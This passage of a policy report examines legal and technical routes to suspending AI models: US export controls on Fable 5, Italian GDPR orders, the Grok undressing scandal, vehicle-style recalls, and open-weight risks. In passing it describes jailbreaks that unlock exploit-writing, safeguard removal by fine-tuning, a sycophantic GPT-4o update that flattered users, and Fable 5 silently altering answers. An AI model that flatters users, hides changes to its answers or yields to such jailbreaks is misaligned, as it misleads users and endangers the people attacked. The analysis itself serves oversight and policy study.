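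Whichever ground Commerce relies on, there must still be an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export normally means sending an item out of the United States, but it also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to a visiting Indian colleague may need the same licence as one who emails it to India. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.

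### Whether using a hosted model is a release

The strength of the argument depends on who is using the model and where:

| Person | Type of export | What Commerce would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer on a work visa who handles the weights | Deemed export | The weights are controlled technology |
| Canadian student who uses Fable 5 in Boston | Deemed export | Fable 5's answers reveal controlled technology or source code |
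| Canadian programmer who uses Fable 5 in Toronto | Export from the United States | Something controlled leaves the country, although the weights do not |

Commerce's case is strongest against the engineer, because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have affected customers, and Rozenshtein points out that it could also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

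However, BIS (2009) concluded in an opinion on cloud computing that selling customers computing power over the internet is not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends them no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask customers about their nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions are still on BIS's website.

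The 2014 opinion does accept that a provider may export technology even when it exports no software. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation may be "technology" under the rules. This is probably the government's best argument, but it covers only answers of that kind, while Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and invoices. The fact that a user could have asked for something dangerous is not enough either. *Get Ready Here They Come* explains that, under the 2016 rule that defined "release", theoretical or potential access does not count unless it reveals technology.

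Commerce could also argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training a second model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison helps the student in Boston more than the programmer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States.

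Published software is also exempt from the rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example through a subscription open to anyone. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, so Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence. Commerce would answer that subscribers receive only the model's replies, not the software. But in that case, it is hard to see how Anthropic released the software to them. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. It would most help a developer that had published its model's weights, although models with published weights are the hardest to recall.

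In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have that power. Together, the bill and BIS's own opinions make the order look weak as applied to ordinary customers, though the bill isn't conclusive because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

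Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to hosted models, but a weaker one for reading the present rules as if they already covered them.

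### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to speak, and language models mostly produce text. In *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that the government may still regulate it for reasons such as national security. A court would therefore probably ask how narrowly officials had drawn the restriction. Officials could defend a limit on working exploits, which function more like tools than opinions, but would find it much harder to defend an order that also stopped foreign nationals from getting help with everyday writing.

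A related objection is statutory. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law on economic sanctions, protects "informational materials" such as books and films from its controls. Harvard Law Review says the export regulations lack this limit, but 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(4) forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power on anything the Act protects in this way. Commerce would lose one of its two grounds if a model or its answers are informational materials. No court appears to have decided whether they are.

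### A settlement without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, lost access to Fable 5 because it has developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no export classification covers cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the order was legal.

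A future challenger would face the same difficulty if Commerce withdrew its order before a judgment. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't just argue that the evidence was poor. Anthropic chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer suggests may get faster results than a lawsuit. That is probably right for a company whose main product is offline, but negotiating sets no precedent for the next company to rely on.

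Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, points out that the detailed terms are secret. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. It did not define what would count as a breach or promise a hearing or an appeal.

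Anthropic says it promised to give officials early access to major models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and provide staff and computing power for government research. To fix what it considers a minor flaw, it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also wrongly blocks routine coding requests more often.

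According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers had learned from the episode that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they stay outside the process in Executive Order 14409. His statement supports the critics who say the order's voluntary reviews are licensing in practice.

### Other American powers to stop a model

State law currently provides for fines but not recalls. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials an express power to suspend a model because it is dangerous. A developer can satisfy New York's registration rule by filing paperwork. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

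Consumer protection law can go further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some of its settlements have removed AI tools from use. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The FTC has to show a deceptive claim or substantial harm to consumers, and its investigations often take years. FTC action is therefore better suited to a voice-cloning service whose operator falsely claims to check for consent than to a newly released model that can write exploits.

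The president could also try the emergency economic powers. They cover more kinds of transaction than export law does, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review describes them as an even weaker legal basis than the export rules. One obstacle is the protection for informational materials. Another is that the existing emergency order on information technology concerns imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

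Bills before Congress would change this. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap over hosted models, but it has no test for deciding which of them are dangerous. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a licensing system. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses. Meanwhile, Commerce could make its own practice more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary export classification, so that every developer would know the threshold.

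### Amodei's proposal and the case against licensing

Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

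The June order met few of these conditions. Commerce published no assessment or standard, and the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted the company, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but Anthropic had no way to find out whether it had.

Licensing and a power to block can both keep a model off the market, but only licensing makes developers wait for approval. A slow or understaffed licensing agency therefore delays every release. With a power to block, developers can go ahead unless officials act, so a slow agency lets dangerous models through. Amodei's wording fits a power to block better, though mandatory assessment before release would bring it close to licensing. Anthropic could afford such assessments more easily than a small competitor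 could.

Opponents of licensing can also cite the June case. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified taking a model off the market, nobody could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Hoefer doubts that agencies have the expertise to judge what a model adds to an adversary's options, since they would need up-to-date knowledge of every competing model. They might instead ask only whether a model has any sensitive capability, and nearly all frontier models do. Mistakes would also hurt defenders. Axios reported that losing the two models weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. Foreign models would remain available, including the Chinese one that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests.

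Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But without a statute, the government still has the power it used in June, and companies have no published criteria or hearing to protect them. The objections are a strong case against requiring a licence for every advanced model, but a weaker one against a narrow power to stop a particular model.

The best argument for letting officials act before they are certain is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A statute could let them act early through an emergency order that expires after two weeks unless an outside assessor confirms the risk. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to produce its evidence by 26 June or let Fable 5 return.

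## Suspension under data protection, online safety and product safety law

Three years before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, got a leading chatbot taken offline in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has no rules on dangerous capabilities. Governments have since stopped other AI services under laws on illegal content. Under American car regulation, officials can also get software repaired while people keep using it.

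### Italy's orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a company that can't process the data of people in Italy can't serve them.

OpenAI had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order without waiting for the full board, which ratified it on 8 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, gives the reasons for the order, including false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13.

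The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. On 11 April, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline of 30 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante lifted the order on 28 April, after OpenAI had published more information about its use of data and given people more rights over it. The suspension lasted about four weeks.

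According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025. The court annulled it a year later without examining the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, so the Garante should have handed the file over to the Irish authority.

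The judgment concerned the fine, but the same rule limits what the Garante could do to ChatGPT today. Article 66 of the GDPR still lets a national authority act alone in an urgent case, but only on its own territory and for up to three months.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU establishment. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the website still worked in Italy for people who had already registered. The Garante concluded that the GDPR did apply and found several breaches, including inadequate safeguards for data stored in China. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

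This order had no end date, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it. It was hard to enforce against a company with no office in the EU. It also did not affect the model's weights, which DeepSeek had published that month and anyone in Italy could run.

### Grok's sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in xAI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's post asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly under her picture. The targets included celebrities, politicians and private individuals, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) describes images of children in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. Labels like those Article 50 of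 the AI Act requires would have done little to help the victims.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or some 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, but it is an estimate based on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, and the researchers also had to judge age from appearance.

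Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and objected that X, in its replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. The blocks cut off harmless uses of Grok, and users could get around them by hiding their location with a virtual private network. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia conditionally restored it on 1 February.

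xAI changed Grok in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but did not stop them. Five days later X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Reuters then found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said explicitly that the person had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recalled. In one round of those tests, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests.

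The blocks probably helped bring about the January changes, but X also faced public anger and several investigations, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

### The UK and EU investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. In February and March it tested X and Grok from its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a weakness in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom had published no provisional decision by early December.

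The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), officials are examining whether X should have sent them a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. That duty is a form of pre-deployment assessment that applies because of the feature's effect on the platform, regardless of the model's size.

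X's risk reports look like a weak defence. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to include it in the reports. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the DSA and order interim measures in urgent cases. It had apparently ordered no interim measures over Grok, and the case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle sees the case as a reason to enforce existing law vigorously before adding new provisions.

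The first day of the AI Act's ban on undressing tools gives her some support. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The sites had received more than 6 million visits from the EU in October. Officials need more than a day to enforce a ban, but the only site that had apparently gone offline was under Estonian law. Operators outside the EU have less to fear from a fine. The Commission has also sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such tools from spreading. This may work better because all three have a lot to lose in Europe.

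### Vehicle recalls by software update

Under US law, a car maker must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Once it decides that such a defect exists, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It must then notify owners, repair the cars free of charge and report regularly on how many it has repaired. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. "Recall" in this law usually means a repair, and owners can often keep driving in the meantime.

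In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed but accepted a recall, and within days began sending cars an update with extra alerts and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed and drivers could undo part of the update.

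NHTSA's defect finding is useful for AI because it covered foreseeable misuse of a feature that worked as designed. A regulator could make the same finding about an image generator that undresses people on request. But NHTSA had hundreds of crashes to study, whereas harm from a model may leave no physical evidence, and the developer may not know who was harmed.

The remedy carries over well to hosted models, but it is harder to show that the repair works because people spend weeks searching for jailbreaks. Drivers may ignore an alert, but they don't usually put that much effort into defeating it.

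Notifying the people affected is more difficult. Car makers can find owners through registration records, and an AI provider can contact its customers and the firms that build on its model. The person in a fake image is often neither, so these notices would not reach the people who most need them.

A recall's completion rate is the share of affected products that the company has repaired. Conventional recalls leave many cars unrepaired because their owners never take them to a garage, while an online update can reach nearly all affected cars. A company can reach 100% within minutes for a model it hosts, but nobody can calculate the rate for an open-weight model because there is no register of copies.

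| Route | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (Italy) | Unlawful use of personal data | ChatGPT: 10 days after a breach; DeepSeek: 2 days after the first questions | People in Italy | ChatGPT returned in four weeks; the DeepSeek order apparently still stands |
| Blocking (Indonesia and Malaysia) | Sexual images of real people | About two weeks after the images began to spread | One country each | Grok returned in 12 to 22 days |
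| Online safety (UK and EU) | A platform's failure to control illegal content | Investigations within weeks, no decision after ten months | UK or EU users | Some changes by X, but no order or fine over Grok |
| Vehicle safety (US) | Unreasonable risk to safety | 28 months to a recall, then days to a repair | About 2 million cars | A repair, then an inquiry into whether it worked |

### Why these laws fit synthetic media best

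Data protection and online safety law require officials to identify personal data that a company has misused, unlawful content, or a group of people at risk from that content. A fake sexual image usually involves all three. The Garante was therefore able to use its power over personal data against Clothoff, an undressing app, in October 2025, much as it had against DeepSeek.

Exploits are hard to bring under these laws because they usually contain no personal data, security researchers can often write and keep them lawfully, and nobody knows who the victim is until someone uses one. Persuasion is even harder to cover, because political argument is mostly lawful and, as with incident reporting, there is rarely an identifiable victim. The DSA comes closest to covering it, since the largest platforms must also assess risks to elections and public debate. But that duty falls on the platform where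 messages spread, and may not cover a chatbot that persuades people in private conversations.

Data protection law could still stop a model with strong cyber skills, because the training data for large models nearly always includes some personal data. The company would then have to correct its use of data, but would not have to limit what the model can do. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after giving users better information and more rights, and a model that writes exploits could return in the same way, still able to write them. Article 93 of the AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission act on the risk the model poses.

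### What the UK can order today

Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can order a company to stop processing personal data. It opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February.

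On the same day, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it searches several websites or databases, lets users share content with one another, or can generate pornography. Even then, the Act does not cover everything the chatbot produces. Ministers promised that month to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, but those duties do not appear to apply to all of them yet.

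Ofcom also can't act as fast as the Garante did. It can seek a court order only while a breach continues, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. A site can therefore avoid an order by blocking British users, then reopen to them later. Even an interim order needs about as much evidence as a full one. The letter suggests giving Ofcom the power to require urgent interim action from a company directly, with suitable safeguards.

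Fines have had little effect on small foreign services. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers, but only two had paid, a total of £135,000. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more reliably because they usually have assets in Britain.

None of these laws gives a British regulator a clear power to suspend a model because it can write dangerous exploits or is unusually persuasive. The AI Security Institute can warn the developer and ministers can press it to act, but the developer could refuse. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that agreement on international principles should come first.

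## Carrying out a suspension and deciding when to lift it

The provider's engineers have to carry out the suspension, whatever law a government relies on. They can usually do something less drastic than shutting down the whole model, and their choice determines how many harmless uses stop along with the dangerous one.

### From one blocked behaviour to a full shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of measures for hosted models, from banning single users to cutting the power at the data centre. The table lists the main ones from narrow to broad.

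| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one behaviour | Requests that a filter or a new instruction catches | Harmless requests that look similar | Hours for an instruction, days or weeks for a retrained classifier |
| Switch off one function | Everything that needs the function, such as running code | Products built on that function | Minutes, if engineers built the switch beforehand |
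| Limit access to vetted users | Misuse by everyone else | Service for most customers | Minutes with a list ready, otherwise days or weeks |
| Return to an earlier model | Whatever only the newer model can or will do | Products tuned to the newer model | About a day in OpenAI's GPT-4o case |
| Shut down | All new use of the hosted model | Everything that depends on the model | Hours, including resellers |

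Filtering requests or switching off one function works only if the problem is confined to what the measure blocks. A filter may be enough if a jailbreak unlocks one technique, but not if the jailbreak is universal, because the attacker can just ask for something else. Switching off a function suits synthetic media, since a developer can stop an image generator from editing uploaded photographs and still let it draw landscapes. A model that manipulates people does so in ordinary conversation, so there is no separate function to switch off.

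Providers can also limit how many requests each account can send while they investigate. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 200 tries. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests an hour gets about five successes an hour, and a limit of 20 requests an hour cuts that to about one every ten hours. But an attacker with 50 accounts could still send 1,000 requests an hour, so the limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

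Measures can be combined. For a model that helps someone design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping access for safety-critical customers and moving everyone else to the previous model. This works only if the previous model lacks the dangerous skill. Claude Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for Fable 5 in June 2026, but it could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

Users also need to know that a block exists. At launch, Fable 5 altered its answers to suspected distillation requests without telling users, and researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and began sending such requests openly to Opus 4.8. Disclosing a block makes it easier for attackers to probe, but customers can't distinguish an undisclosed block from a fault.

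### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o without a government order. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

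None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement. The company has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the metrics look good.

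OpenAI could restore normal service without first proving that a repair worked, because the previous version had already been in wide use.

### What the June 2026 shutdown disrupted

The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much harder to carry out as written. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Better customer records would have helped only partly, because when a software firm builds on a model, the provider sees the firm's account and not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls could also cover foreign employees who use a model indirectly, through internal tools or agents. A list of approved organisations, like the one Commerce accepted for Mythos 5 two weeks later, is far easier to apply.

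Other companies had to cut access too. Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). IsDown also recorded that requests to Fable 5 began to fail at Netlify, a web company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models.

Some businesses may not have known they depended on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for it in sales platforms and coding tools, especially software that automatically adopts a provider's newest model. They also had to check whether a substitute met their promises to customers and their industry's rules. In CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research non-profit, complained that necessary services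 could stop without proper notice or a right to appeal.

The disruption was probably milder than it would be for an established model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either by then, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once thousands of products depend on a model.

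Security staff also lost a tool. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that security teams use exploit demonstrations like the one in Amazon's report to work out how to protect their systems.

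The complaint has some merit because much defensive work was under way. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But the order named only the two newer models, and Fable 5's filters already blocked much security work, so defenders probably lost less than the letter implied.

After Commerce lifted the controls, users of Anthropic's own platforms got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that within days some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

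Anthropic had also started with a very broad biology filter so that people could use Fable 5 while the company worked on a more precise one. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a few weeks, as long as someone counts the harmless requests the filter blocks and sets a date for reducing their number.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All these measures assume that the provider controls access to the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have taken back in the same way. It has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. Four kinds of copy are out of a provider's reach:

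- Downloaded weights keep working on their owners' computers, even offline.
- Fine-tuned versions circulate as separate files under other names. Developers have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out.
- Stolen weights may never appear on a public site, so nobody knows how many copies exist.
- A model that someone trained on another model's outputs has weights of its own. Switching off the original only prevents further copying.

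If one company's model leaks, another company may also have to suspend its own. In one hypothetical scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers use a leaked model to develop prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company suspends access even for vetted customers, because the leaked model could help attackers hack into their accounts.

Officials and companies can still reduce the harm. Hosting sites can remove the original files and any modified versions they find, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that limits on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run the model. Refusing matters most for the largest models, which take substantial hardware and expertise to run. It doesn't prevent someone from running a voice-cloning program on their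 own laptop.

For a model with strong cyber skills, the best remaining remedy is to patch the software it can attack, but patching is slow. Anthropic's Glasswing project had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by the time the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) appeared in June, and only 97 of them (6%) had a fix. The share has probably risen since, because many of the reports were recent. Where no patch exists, a warning at least lets a hospital disconnect an exposed machine, or a bank stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

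### Assessing open weights before release

A provider can monitor a hosted model after release and correct mistakes, but it has to finish assessing an open-weight model before the first download. That assessment has to test what other people could turn the model into. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommend that evaluators fine-tune the model for harmful tasks themselves and judge the most harmful version they can produce. They would also set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

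Few safeguards on open-weight models survive fine-tuning. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can restore dangerous knowledge that leading methods had made it "unlearn". Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better, at least for biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Until someone shows that it can, assessors should assume that anyone who downloads an open-weight model will get its full cyber capability.

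A developer can still recall a model for a while if it hosts the model before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model, then more users got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. The hosted phase can reveal unexpected uses and jailbreaks, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning will bring out, so it can't replace the worst-case test.

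Requiring such tests for every small model would be a heavy burden. Tse and colleagues accept lighter checks for models well below the frontier, since these models add little to what attackers can already download.

### What to prepare before release

A shutdown plan should be rehearsed, and it should specify what happens to a half-finished task, such as a batch of payments, because some of an agent's actions are irreversible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what engineers may need to restore an earlier version, including its configuration, the matching tool versions and the settings that route requests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is stricter. It requires a model to stop safety-relevant work if other systems depend on it so heavily that nobody can shut it down safely, and not to resume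 until it can be shut down safely.

Customers need a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or people. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that human staff count as a fallback only if there are enough of them and they regularly practise working without the AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes making hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for keeping a minimum service running, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Current law does not require them to be able to provide that service without AI.

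The provider should first notify customers whose failure could hurt someone, so it needs to know who they are. Its contracts should exempt emergency suspensions from any guarantee of continuous service. Otherwise, it may restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying refunds. Resellers need matching terms. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors had partial procedures for slowing, suspending or retiring a model, and that Google's cloud had specific revocation terms for Mythos and Fable.

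The plan also has to name who decides. In another scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night, and the head of the security team shuts it down at about 5 a.m. while the chief executive is asleep. One person on duty should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should require at least two people, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken restart.

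### Evidence for lifting a suspension

A provider that wants its model back in use should show that it understands the cause and that the repair withstands new attacks. Blocking only the reported technique isn't enough, because attackers will vary it. Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier covered only the technique in Amazon's report, and apparently nobody published the results of CAISI's tests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on tests and how much on negotiation.

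The provider should also search its records for anyone who used the flaw before the suspension. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. The provider should then measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks, and have people ready to respond if the repair fails. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

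### A suspension from finding to return

Suppose a developer hosts Alder, a model with strong coding skills, and sells it directly and through two cloud companies. On Tuesday 9 March 2027, the developer's staff confirm a jailbreak that makes Alder write working exploits for hospital software.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 10:00 | Two engineers reproduce the jailbreak in 14 of 20 tries |
| 10:15 | The duty manager switches off Alder's ability to run code and adds an emergency filter |
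| 11:00 | Reworded prompts still succeed in 6 of 20 tries. The duty manager decides to limit Alder to vetted users and move everyone else to the previous model, which fails to write the exploits even with its safeguards off |
| 11:10 | Staff phone hospitals and emergency services that use Alder, then email other customers and post a public notice |
| 11:30 | The developer's own servers switch over, and the clouds follow by 14:00 |
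| 10 March | Logs show that one account used the jailbreak to break into a clinic. The developer closes the account and tells the clinic, the software's maker and the authorities |
| 17 March | Engineers finish a retrained classifier |
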